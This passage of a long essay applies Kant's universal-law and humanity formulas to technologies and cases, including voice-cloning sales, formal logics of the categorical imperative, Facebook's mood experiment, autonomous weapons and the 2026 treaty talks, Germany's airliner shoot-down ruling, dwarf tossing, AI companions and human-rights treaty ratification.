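The American philosopher Barbara Herman accepts that the test does not itself supply the right description of an action. She argues that people must already understand their actions before applying the test, and that they do so through what she calls rules of moral salience, which they usually acquire as they grow up. These rules alert a person to "moral danger" and indicate which acts need a justification, but they do not create duties. Someone who had learned them would see at once that the seller's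 call is a deception, and would not describe it as a use of audio software.

O'Neill doubts that this leaves the formula enough of a role, because rules that already pick out what matters about an act may be an independent basis for moral judgment. In the seller's case, however, the rules only flag the deception, and the formula is still needed to test whether his reason for deceiving could hold for everyone. The more serious difficulty is that people learn these rules from their communities. Someone who has learned to regard a voice as part of a person will describe an advertisement that uses a cloned voice differently from someone who regards a voice as a sound, and both could then apply Kant's formula correctly and reach different results.

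### Singh's and Olson's logics

Computer scientists have tried to write the test in a formal language, which forces them to state every assumption. Singh wrote it in a logic of obligation using Isabelle, a program that checks and finds proofs. Her maxims have three parts (circumstances, act and goal), and she follows the practical reading, under which a maxim is prohibited if it would not be effective once everyone willed it. Her version passes all eight of the checks she drew up from moral intuition and the literature on Kant, while an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two.

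The program proves that lying is wrong and joking is not. Singh defines a lie as a falsehood whose goal requires someone to believe it, and assumes that people stop believing a statement if everyone says it falsely. A joke can succeed even if no one believes it, so joking passes the test. By the same reasoning, a comedian may clone a politician's voice for a sketch if the humour does not depend on fooling the audience.

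Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, builds on this work with a new logic, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. Olson's maxims have only an act and a purpose. Six rules describe causes and rational willing:

- If an act causes a result, then whenever someone does the act, the result follows.
- Nobody who wills something also wills its opposite.
- Whoever wills something wills everything that follows from it.
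- Willing anything at all has preconditions, such as being alive.
- Someone who acts for a purpose does the act and wills the purpose.
- Someone who acts for a purpose takes the act to cause it.

The logic then turns a maxim into a universal law by replacing names with variables. Olson's example is Karli, who makes a false promise to Jan to get money for travel. The universal version is:

∀a₁: Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂: Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))

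In the universal-law version of the maxim, everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. A maxim is permissible if and only if one can will both it and its universal law without contradiction.

In Karli's case, the proof uses three background facts: somebody else also wants travel money, a promise brings money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. Under the universal law, the other person who wants money makes a false promise, so nobody believes such promises and promising does not bring money. Karli wills this result because she wills the law. But in acting on her maxim, she also wills that her promise will bring her money. The second rule excludes willing a thing and its opposite, so the maxim is impermissible.

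In the second proof, Karli murders a rival candidate to get a job and hold it securely. Under the universal law, someone else who wants the job murders her, so killing her rival does not secure it. In the third, Karli never helps anyone so that she has time for leisure. Every rational agent needs some help to live, so in willing the law she wills a world in which she is not alive, yet she must be alive to will anything. Olson classes the first two as contradictions in conception and the third as a contradiction in the will, but notes that Herman classes murder as a contradiction in the will.

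The logic defines an obligation to do something for a given purpose as a ban on not doing it for that purpose. The third proof therefore has the odd result that Karli must help someone in order to have leisure time. Kant's duty to help others has no such aim.

The rules also seem to condemn harmless mistakes. Suppose someone takes a herb to cure a cold, and the background facts include that the herb does not work. By the sixth rule, this person wills that the herb cures colds. In this type of logic a known fact follows from anything, so by the third rule the person also wills that the herb does not cure colds. This contradiction arises before anyone imagines a universal law.

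Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim because people can tailor them to get the verdict they want. Replacing names also helps, since "Karli" becomes "everyone" and "Jan" becomes "someone". Circumstances sometimes matter, though. Olson contrasts Karli's murder of Jan with a knife with a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save the patient's life, and explains that the different purpose makes the surgery permissible. But the purpose would be the same if the patient had refused the operation. To tell the two operations apart, the description of the act has to include the patient's consent, which puts a circumstance back into the maxim. Olson acknowledges that the logic assumes well-described maxims, and that describing a murder as destroying "a collection of cells" might make it permissible. Singh keeps circumstances in the maxim and concedes that her system cannot yet tell which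 ones are morally relevant.

The logic also cannot express "few" or "most". One of the three facts assumed in the first proof is that people believe promises only if nobody breaks them, which is false, since lenders accept some bad debts. Olson plans to add these quantities. Until then, the logic cannot represent the seller's case, which depends on whether more than a tenth of the calls are fake.

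Sanwoolu (2025) proposes letting AI systems handle the description, arguing that they can use the formula to form and test maxims without being moral agents in Kant's sense. Sanwoolu also argues that transformer models, the type behind current chatbots, have a functional equivalent of practical judgment that can pick out the morally important facts. If so, training would play the part that upbringing plays in Herman's account, and O'Neill's doubt would apply again. A model that reliably picked out the important facts would have done the hardest part before applying the formula.

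*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions* (2026) takes another approach, comparing four models on how they deliberate, whether they recognise other people as having claims of their own, and whether they apply their principles in the same way across contexts. The last measure is a proxy for Kant's demand that a maxim hold for everyone. Such consistency is useful to measure, but it is a weaker demand than Kant's, because a model could meet it by helping every seller clone a relative's voice, however they worded the request.

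## Testing a use with Kant's humanity formula

Under the universal-law test, the father who hears his daughter's cloned voice matters only because the call affects the share of calls people can still trust. Kant's second formula, at 4:429 of the *Groundwork* in the standard page numbering, applies to him directly because it forbids treating him merely as a means and not also as an end. The "humanity" it protects is the capacity to reason and to choose one's own purposes. Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, explains that people with this capacity are not things to manipulate, use or discard to satisfy someone's wants.

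A patient may use a surgeon as a means, but a bus company that hides faulty brakes from a driver uses her merely as a means, because she is taking part in something she doesn't know about. Kant makes the same argument about a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan. The lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him", and so cannot share the borrower's end. Philosophers have built rival tests from the two ideas in Kant's sentence, agreeing to the act and sharing its end.

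### Consent, possible consent and shared ends

The simplest test is whether the person actually agreed. Hospitals and research ethics committees rely on it because anyone can check a signature. But people sign terms they have not read, or sign because they have no real alternative, and an unconscious accident victim has not agreed to the surgery that saves her life.

In *Between Consenting Adults*, O'Neill instead asks whether the person had a genuine chance to agree or refuse. Deception removes that chance because the victim doesn't know what is going on, and coercion removes it because the victim can't say no. The person needs to know only the fundamental features of the plan. For example, a patient must know if she is part of an experiment, but she doesn't need to know which thread the surgeon uses.

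In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard adds the idea of sharing the end, arguing that a lie stops the other person from choosing whether to contribute to the liar's purpose. A lender who hands over money knowing that the borrower will never repay it is making a gift, so the false promise gets the borrower a loan only if the lender believes it.

The two ideas can give different results. Suppose a gambling app publishes its odds honestly, but its designers tune it to keep people playing after they meant to stop. Players know the rules and can delete the app, so they have a chance to refuse. But no player could share the aim of making her lose more than she intended.

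The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that both versions condemn too much. In *On What Matters*, he points out that an unconscious person can neither agree nor refuse, yet rescuing her is plainly right. He proposes asking whether people could rationally consent if they knew the relevant facts and had the power to choose how others treated them. He also denies that treating someone merely as a means is always wrong. His example is a gangster who regards a coffee seller as he would a vending machine and would rob the seller if it were worth the trouble. The gangster's attitude is bad, but he does the seller no wrong because he pays for his coffee. If Parfit is right, a company that despises its customers does not wrong them by selling them a fair product, and good intentions do not excuse selling a deceptive one.

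Samuel Kerstein, an American philosopher, uses a tennis tournament as a counterexample to the shared-end test. A player who tries to win has an end that the opponent can't share, yet nobody thinks this wrongs the opponent. The natural repair is to count only the end they do share, a fair match. But this brings back the problem of choosing a description, because the gambling company can say that it shares the end of "entertainment" with its players.

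### An experiment on news feeds

These accounts give a judge of a technology four questions:

1. Does the plan need these particular people's presence or behaviour in order to work?
2. Did they know its fundamental features, and could they refuse without a heavy loss?
3. Would the plan still work if they knew about it?
4. Knowing the facts, would each of them have good reason to agree?

The first establishes whether anybody is using them at all. The second comes from O'Neill, the third from Korsgaard and the fourth from Parfit.

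In 2014 Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues published an experiment on 689,003 of the site's users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook showed one group fewer posts with positive words and another group fewer posts with negative words. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand. The researchers treated users' acceptance of the data policy when they joined as informed consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern about this.

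The study depended on the users' reactions, so the researchers were using the users. The answer to the second question counts against the study, because users could not refuse an experiment they had never heard of, and a general policy did not tell them that the company might try to alter their moods. The answer to the third question is mixed. Users who knew which posts were missing might have reacted differently, so the researchers had reason to hide who was in which group, but they had no such reason to hide the experiment. They could have recruited volunteers and warned them that their feeds might change at some point in the next year, just as medical researchers tell patients that some of them will get a placebo.

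Parfit's question is the most favourable to Facebook. The effect was tiny and the knowledge was useful, so a well-informed user might have had good reason to agree. But asking about hypothetical consent makes most sense when the person can't be asked, as with the accident victim, and Facebook could have asked its users. Facebook's best defence is that software always selects which posts people see, so no user had a neutral feed to lose. That would excuse a trial of two button colours, which few people would count as fundamental, but it is less convincing for an attempt to change how people feel.

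### Wronging people without using them

A use can fail the second half of the formula, "always at the same time as an end", without exploiting anyone. During the Covid-19 pandemic, exam bodies in Britain and elsewhere could not hold exams and used algorithms to work out grades from past results. Ulgen, in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, objects that this reduced students to "mere statistics", because a system decided a student's future from averages and other people's results, and no one exercised judgement about her. The exam bodies were not using the students for some other purpose, since the grades were for the students.

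The requirement to treat people as ends matters most for weapons, because a soldier who shoots an enemy usually doesn't use him for anything. On Kerstein's account, one person uses another only if he intends the other's presence or participation to help bring about his own end. The soldier wants the enemy out of the way and would be just as satisfied if the enemy had stayed at home. Killing people to terrify the survivors, however, does use the dead. For ordinary attacks, an opponent of autonomous weapons has to show that using them fails to treat the target as an end.

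### Weapons that select and attack people

*A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force without human intervention, so a drone whose pilot picks the target does not qualify. The Red Cross considers autonomous weapons already a reality, whereas NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that humans remain in control for now, though very remotely. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but not on a wide scale.

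Ulgen's case against autonomous weapons starts from Kant's view that people are objective ends because nothing equivalent can replace them. Relative ends depend on what somebody happens to want. A commander who sends a machine to kill a person in the hope of preventing harm to others puts a relative end above an objective one. Any wrongs the target has done make no difference, because Ulgen holds that dignity rests on the capacity for reason, which people keep when they act badly. She would allow autonomous weapons to track and identify people, but not to kill them.

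By this argument, a soldier who kills with a rifle in the same hope would also act wrongly. Ulgen treats war as an exception to the duty not to harm others, so she needs a reason why the exception does not cover machines. Her reason is that they create what she calls a "hierarchy of human dignity". An army that replaces its soldiers with machines protects them completely while exposing the people on the other side. The programmers and commanders neither decide to kill a particular person nor see what follows. Part of this also applies to remote pilots, whom Ulgen includes in her list. In the later chapter she cites evidence that drone pilots thousands of miles away are less inhibited about killing, so having a human make the decision does not guarantee much reflection.

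In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that it might be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even an enemy fighter, and even if autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war and save lives on average. If so, no level of technical competence could justify it. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* quotes him as saying, "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter." He argued that a human being should make the decision and bear the moral burden of each life lost. Because machines "lack morality and mortality", nobody bears that burden when one of them decides.

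In later papers, including one with "dying a dignified death" in its title, Heyns put the argument in terms of dignity. He argued that the machine treats its target as a pattern of data, and that no one is present to consider whether the target needs to die at all. A Red Cross expert quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) likewise objects that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

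### A bomb does not respect its victim either

One objection to the dignity argument is that older weapons are no better. An artillery shell cannot respect anyone, and the crew that fires it may never learn whom it killed. The British computer scientist Amanda Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and that campaigners should not rely too heavily on the argument.

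Heyns could answer that the duty to respect the target falls on people, and the artillery crew at least includes people who decided on this attack and could have called it off. But somebody also decides to launch an autonomous weapon. The difference is how specific the human decision is about who will die. A sniper decides to kill a particular man, and a bomber crew decides to destroy a particular building. An officer who sends out an armed drone to search for an hour may decide only that it should kill anyone in the valley who carries a rifle. Someone who lays a landmine decides to kill or maim anyone who steps on it, perhaps years later.

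On this view, there is no sharp moral line between autonomous weapons and others. Using an autonomous weapon confined to one trench for two minutes could be more respectful than shelling a whole town. Heyns's position is consistent for landmines, at one end of the scale, since he cites the lack of human decision as one reason states banned them. A person who accepts his argument should also object to some long-standing uses of ordinary artillery.

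### Whether fewer deaths settle it

The other reply, which Heyns's report sets out fairly, is that the weapons might save lives. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching person is a civilian may shoot at once out of fear. A robot has no life to lose, so it can move closer and fire only if someone fires at it. Some experts cited in the report argue that if machines obeyed the laws of war better than people do, states might have a duty to use them.

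Suppose that 10,000 drivers fail to stop at military checkpoints, almost all of them confused civilians. Frightened soldiers would kill 20 of the civilians by mistake, and the machines would kill 5. Ulgen argues that counting lives in this way treats the people sacrificed as objects. That objection is powerful when someone kills one person in order to save others, but the five deaths at the checkpoints are not a means of saving the other drivers. Every driver also faces a lower risk with the machines, about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 500, and so has good reason to prefer them. The machines therefore do better than the soldiers on Parfit's version of the consent test, and a Kantian can't simply dismiss the numbers as utilitarian.

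The second question, about the chance to refuse, supports the other side. A soldier who surrenders is refusing the fight, and the laws of war require the enemy to accept this. Heyns doubted that robots could tell when soldiers were surrendering. A weapon that cannot recognise a surrender takes away the target's last chance to refuse, however well it performs on average. This objection is partly technical and would weaken if the software became good at recognising surrender. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, tells NPR that the ethical concern about algorithms deciding who dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

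Another of Heyns's arguments does not depend on the quality of the software. Soldiers sometimes show mercy by sparing an enemy they could lawfully kill. An army of machines that did exactly the legal minimum would never do this, but it would also lack the panic and cruelty that make soldiers kill people they should not. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and comparing them would not settle the question for someone who thinks mercy is valuable in itself.

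The humanity formula therefore strongly supports banning weapons that cannot recognise surrender, or whose operators can't predict whom they will attack. Whether it supports banning a weapon that reliably kills fewer innocent people than soldiers would is much more disputable. The formula gives no reason to ban a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because the target is not a person.

### The treaty talks

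In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line in a joint statement, quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. They asked states to start negotiating a binding treaty. According to Jurist, the UN and the Red Cross wanted the treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that deliberately target people.

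The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Support for some kind of action was broad, with 163 countries voting for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a draft protocol within a year.

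The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. The United States proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, and Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the result. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

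Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will then decide whether it is binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

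The governments disagreed mainly about whether existing law covers autonomous weapons, not about Kant. Russia maintained that it does, while most participants replied that the laws of war were not designed for machines that choose targets. A state could accept everything Heyns wrote about dignity and still prefer voluntary rules, for example because it expected its enemies to ignore a ban.

### Who counts, and who is being used

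A target in war is clearly a person, but in other cases someone must decide who counts as a person before applying the formula. Kantians already find it hard to explain the dignity of infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, and Ulgen notes that the same objection applies to the dead. Her emphasis on the capacity for reason, rather than its use, includes people who are asleep, confused or behaving irrationally. It helps less with the dead, who have lost that capacity, or with embryos, which have not yet developed it.

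Suppose a company builds a chatbot from a dead woman's messages so that her family can talk to it. If she agreed or refused in her will, many people would consider the matter settled. If she left no instructions, a Kantian has to decide whether a dead person can still be used merely as a means. Kant thought that slander could wrong a person after death, so he did not believe that dying ends all of a person's claims. But he did not derive a rule from this for what else the living may do with what the dead leave behind.

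Applying the formula to future people raises a stranger problem, which Parfit made famous. Suppose a government saves money by storing radioactive waste badly, and the store leaks three centuries later. The policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so the people harmed by the leak would probably never have been born under the safer policy. If their lives are worth living, each of them would have some reason to accept the decision. Under Parfit's question, the policy is therefore acceptable, though almost everyone would call it reckless. O'Neill's question doesn't help either, because people who do not yet exist cannot refuse either policy.

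The word "used" is hard to apply when a technology is used on many people at once. When the Metropolitan Police scanned faces in London, it did not need the innocent passers-by, because the search for wanted people would have gone just as well if any one of them had stayed at home. By the first of the four questions, the police were not using that person, so her complaint has to rest on being treated as a suspect or on her privacy.

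Training an AI model on billions of web pages is harder to classify. The company needs the pages, but no particular one, and the model would be much the same without any one writer's work. The company therefore seems to use none of the writers individually, yet without all of them there would be no model. Asking each writer for permission may be impractical, but the company could announce its plans and let people withdraw their work before training, which would give them O'Neill's chance to refuse. Few writers will see such a notice, however, so it is unclear whether that chance would be genuine. The data policy that Facebook's users accepted raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

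## When the two tests give different answers

A hijacked airliner is harder to judge than the military checkpoints because the state may be able to save people on the ground only by killing the passengers. Weighing the lives at stake can favour shooting the plane down, but Germany's highest court held that human dignity forbids it.

### The hijacked airliner

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands. With this case and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, the German parliament passed a law in 2005 that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane, but only if it was evidently going to be used to kill people and nothing else would stop it.

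Six people who often flew challenged the law, and the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void. One reason was the division of powers, because the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in this kind of emergency. The other was that the law violated the right to life, read together with human dignity. The judges held that the state would treat the crew and passengers as mere objects, "killed as a means to save others".

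Alexy's formula can give a different answer. Killing the passengers is a serious interference, scored 4, and the deaths on the ground are equally serious. If the air force is certain of the hijackers' plan, then:

W = 4 / 4 = 1

A W of 1 is a stalemate, which Alexy leaves to the legislature, so the law would stand. A judge might reason that the passengers will die within minutes anyway and score their loss as moderate. W then falls to 2/4 = 1/2, and the measure passes outright. If the evidence about the hijackers is only plausible, the two results double, from 1 to 2 and from 1/2 to 1.

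The German judges rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because the constitution protects a life equally however long it will last. They also doubted that the minister would ever know enough, since a pilots' association had told them that interceptors learn little about events on board even in ideal weather. They called it an "entirely preposterous fiction" that passengers consent to being shot down when they board. They accepted that the state must protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

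The same judges applied the ordinary proportionality test to a plane carrying only attackers and found no objection to the use of force. Attackers can turn away at any time, and holding them responsible for their choice respects their ability to choose.

The conventions leave more room for weighing than the German constitution does. Article 2 of the European Convention permits killing where force is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence. In *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted Russia's decision to pump gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, although more than a hundred hostages died, but found that Russia had planned the rescue badly. The Court was willing to weigh a grave risk to innocent people, but the case doesn't settle how it would rule on shooting down a hijacked airliner, because the gas was not meant to kill the hostages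 and most of them survived.

### The object formula and its critics

The airliner ruling rests on the object formula in German law, which holds that the state violates human dignity when it makes a person a mere object. The constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig gave the formula its best-known wording in the 1950s. *Objektformel* (Bratiloveanu, 2014) traces it to Kant's humanity formula. The two are obviously similar, but it is less certain that one came from the other, since Dürig never refers to Kant when he interprets dignity (von der Pfordten, 2009, *On the Dignity of Man in Kant*).

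The object formula is broader than the ban on using people merely as means. The air force does not need the passengers and would prefer an empty plane, so on Kerstein's account it does not use them. The judges' phrase "as a means" is therefore doubtful. Their stronger argument is that the state fails to treat the passengers as ends because it alone decides that they will die. Even this argument is less decisive on Parfit's version of the humanity test, because people who don't know whether they will be in the plane or in the tower have reason to prefer the rule that saves more lives.

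Others object that the idea is too vague to decide cases. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer complained that Kant's rule needs special explanation and modification each time anyone applies it. Mahlmann's *The Basic Law at 60* quotes him, along with a later sceptic who feared that dignity would become a "Trojan horse" for judges' private opinions. The German judges have conceded part of this, since police do not violate a suspect's dignity merely by making the suspect the object of an investigation. Mahlmann adds the case of a prisoner whose cell was flooded with faeces, where nobody was used but dignity still suffered.

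Mahlmann nevertheless defends the formula because it explains what is wrong with slavery and with treating women as less than full persons, and because German courts have rejected fanciful claims, such as one over a misspelt name on a telephone bill. These examples show that the formula works where hardly anyone doubts the answer, but they are weaker evidence that it can decide a case like the airliner.

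Dorf on Law's *Defending the Indefensible* (2006) defends the ruling more narrowly. It argues that an official who thinks the plane must be shot down should face their own conscience and the consequences, because authorising the act in advance would make it normal. This is a good reason not to pass such a law, but it leaves open what the minister should do when the plane is approaching, and a moral test has to answer that.

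### Duties to oneself

Kant can also be stricter than the conventions about what people do to themselves. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, a late work that von der Pfordten quotes, he writes that nobody may use any human being, including themselves, merely as a means.

Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned money from 1991 by letting customers of a discotheque throw him onto an air bed while he wore protective gear. Mayors banned the events. France's highest administrative court upheld the bans in 1995, ruling that respect for human dignity is part of public order. Wackenheim argued that there was no other work for him in France and that dignity "consists in having a job". He took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee, which found no violation in *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002).

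The Committee ruled only on discrimination. It did not consider whether the bans violated his privacy, because he had never raised that complaint in the French courts. The bans applied only to people with dwarfism, and the Committee accepted this because they were "the only persons capable of being thrown". That claim is doubtful, since customers could also throw a light adult of ordinary height. The Committee also accepted that the bans were necessary for public order, which involved considerations of dignity.

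The conventions did not protect Wackenheim's choice, but no convention body has held that his dignity outweighed his privacy. *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* treats the case as a clash between two ideas of human rights, one centred on dignity and the other on people's power to decide for themselves. Germany's ban on peep shows raises the same issue. Sorgner objects in *Kant, Nietzsche and the Moral Prohibition of Treating a Person* that the ban applies even when the dancer freely wants the work, and argues that German law should change.

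Kant gives less support to such bans than their defenders think. He held that the state may enforce duties of law but not duties of virtue, and he counted the duty not to degrade oneself as a duty of virtue. Von der Pfordten notes that Kant gives dignity no significant treatment in his book on law. A consistent Kantian could therefore hold that Wackenheim was wronging himself but that the mayor should not have intervened.

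Suppose an adult subscribes to a sexual AI companion, a chatbot with a fixed personality that exchanges erotic messages with her. It imitates no real person, and the company keeps her messages private. In *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981), the European Court held that Northern Ireland could not punish consenting men for having sex in private merely because others found it shocking. A ban on the companion would likewise need better grounds than disapproval, such as evidence that these apps harm their users.

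Kant would have condemned her, because he held that people who arouse themselves with an imagined partner violate a duty to themselves. He thought nature's purpose for sex was to preserve the species. The same premise led him to condemn homosexuality, so a modern Kantian who rejects that conclusion can hardly apply the premise to chatbots. A concern remains about the user's capacity to choose her own purposes. If the company tunes the companion to make her dependent and then raises the price, it wrongs her as the gambling app wrongs its players. If she enjoys it and can stop, it is hard to say what duty she has broken.

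### Hare's fanatic

People often shorten the universal-law test to the question "Would you accept this if someone did it to you?" The British philosopher R. M. Hare described a fanatic who can answer yes, a Nazi who wants to kill Jews and sincerely agrees that he should die too if he turns out to be Jewish.

A landlord could make the same argument for tenant-screening software that rejects every applicant of a certain religion, saying that it should reject him too if he belonged to that religion. He passes the shortened test, and he also passes the third step of the full test because he would still have the building he wants if every landlord with his aim did the same.

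The fourth step is stricter because Kant asks what a rational person could will, whatever the landlord feels. Everyone needs somewhere to live, so nobody could reasonably will a law that lets landlords shut them out. But this gives only an imperfect duty, which the landlord might claim to meet by housing some other people. The humanity test works better because, although the landlord does not use the applicants for anything, he refuses to treat them as people whose purposes count.

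Article 26 of the civil and political covenant prohibits discrimination on grounds that include religion, whatever the landlord would accept for himself. The Committee confirmed in Wackenheim's case that this protection extends beyond the rights listed elsewhere in the covenant, so it can cover housing. A difference in treatment needs "objective and reasonable grounds", and prejudice does not qualify, however consistently someone holds it. The rejected tenant's complaint would be against a government whose law allowed the software.

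### Four uses compared

The verdicts below depend on the details of each use, and several would change with better evidence.

| Use | Human-rights test | Universal-law test | Humanity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition in London | Undecided: the rules are clear, but the police have not shown necessity | Probably passes: it would still find wanted people if every force used it | Disputed: police do not need the passers-by, but scan them all as possible suspects |
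| Selling in a cloned voice | No direct verdict on the seller: the state must protect his victims | Usually fails: the calls stop working once too many are fake | Fails: the father cannot agree to a deception |
| Autonomous weapons aimed at people | Fails if the weapon cannot spare civilians and people who surrender: the killing is arbitrary | Probably passes: the weapons would still kill if every army had them | Fails if it cannot recognise surrender; disputed for better weapons |
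| Sexual AI companions for adults | Passes: a private choice, which the state needs good grounds to ban | Passes: it works however many people use one | Disputed: fails by Kant's own view of sex, passes without it |

Autonomous weapons divide Kant's own two formulas, so "what Kant says" may not be a single verdict that anyone could combine with the law.

### Ways of combining the verdicts

One rule is that a use must pass both tests. This forbids shooting down the airliner, no matter how certain the facts are. The rule suits people deciding about their own conduct, who lose little by being strict with themselves. It is too strict for legislators, because anyone who accepts Kant's duties to oneself could then veto what other adults do in private.

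Another rule is to apply human rights first and turn to Kant only where the conventions give no answer. The sexual companion passes at once. The treaties do not bind the seller, so Kant's test applies, and he fails it. It is hard to decide what counts as a gap. France argued that the covenant contains no freedom of employment. If that leaves a gap, Kant's duty to oneself could fill it, and Wackenheim would lose his job because of a principle he never accepted. The rule works better if only duties to other people may fill gaps.

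A third approach is to use Kant to interpret the rights themselves. Mahlmann argues that rights are so abstract that judges need some theory to apply them, and that the idea of people as ends in themselves can supply it. The German Federal Constitutional Court took this approach in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004), which concerned police bugging suspects' homes. The judges held that dignity protects a core of private life, such as the expression of intimate feelings, and that no crime is serious enough to justify listening to it. If officers record such a conversation by accident, they must stop and delete the recording. Proportionality applies only to surveillance outside this core.

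Judges still do some weighing when they decide whether a conversation belongs to the core. They consider, among other things, how far it affects other people, and talk about a specific crime falls outside. But officers cannot reopen the question on the ground that a suspect is especially dangerous. The approach is most convincing when dignity limits what the state may do to a person, as it did here. It is less convincing in Wackenheim's case, where France invoked his own dignity to restrict him.

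### Kantian language in regulations

People can use Kant's vocabulary without applying his test. *Between Duty and Discipline* (Hasib and Eko, 2026) finds Kantian commitments in both the EU's AI Act and *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body. The Act bans manipulative systems and requires people who deploy deepfakes to disclose them, and the UN report states that "kill decisions should not be automated".

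Hasib and Eko argue that administrative control absorbs these commitments. Officials sort people and systems into risk classes, monitor them and try to keep the probability of harm low, without having to ask whether a given person has been treated as an end. The AI Act acknowledges that live biometric identification can make people feel constantly watched, but does not ban it in every case. The Act's legal basis is the EU's single market, so respect for rights becomes a condition for selling a product, and the makers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Hasib and Eko want the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable.

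Their evidence is the wording of two documents, which cannot show how regulators behave. They also count transparency and human oversight as Kantian, although a regulator who cared only about reducing harm would want both. Some administrative rules also do what Kant asks. For example, requiring a seller to announce that the voice is synthetic prevents the seller from deceiving the father.

The warning applies better where a preamble mentions dignity but a risk score decides. One can check by looking for a use that the risk assessment would allow but the dignity clause prohibits. The German rule on bugging homes passes this check, because officers must switch off the microphone even when the next thing said might have helped to solve a murder.

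## How much agreement the conventions express

German police must switch off the microphone because Germany's constitution protects dignity and its judges decide what that means. No constitution binds every country in this way. Defenders of the human-rights test therefore often argue that, because nearly every state has ratified the main treaties, a verdict based on them does not impose one culture's values on another. The strength of this argument depends on what the states agreed to. They may agree on the wording of a right, the core cases it covers, which right takes priority when two conflict, or the reasons for having rights. Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the others.

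### Votes and ratifications

The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration by 48 votes to none. The voting record for the UN General Assembly's *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948) lists eight abstentions: the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. According to WABE's *Boundlessly Idealistic, Universal Declaration Of Human Rights Is Still Resisted*, South Africa's apartheid government could not accept a text that condemned racial discrimination, and Saudi Arabia claimed that some of the rights conflicted with Islamic law.

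The other Muslim-majority states that voted, including Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria, all voted in favour. Madrasa Discourses' *The Cairo Declaration and Human Rights* recounts that Iran later described the Declaration as secular and specific to Western culture. However a government votes, its vote is weak evidence of what its people believe.

The UN had 58 members in 1948, four of them African, and has 193 today. Most Africans and many Asians then lived under colonial rule and had no government of their own to vote on the Declaration. This objection applies less to the Covenants, because newly independent states helped negotiate them.

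The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 175 parties to the covenant on civil and political rights and 173 to the one on economic, social and cultural rights, as of 30 April. The convention against torture has 176 parties, the one on women's rights has 189, and the one on children's rights has 196, including a few outside the UN.

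Ratification is better evidence of agreement than a vote because it creates obligations. But governments also ratify to please allies, donors or trading partners, and politics affects votes too. In March 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted *Sixtieth anniversary of the adoption of the International Covenants on Human Rights* (2026) by 26 votes to none, with 21 abstentions. Abstaining did not necessarily mean doubting the Covenants. The British ambassador Sanders (2026) explained in *UN Human Rights Council 61* that the United Kingdom supported the Covenants but abstained because Russia had proposed the text while violating them in Ukraine.

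### What states leave out when they sign

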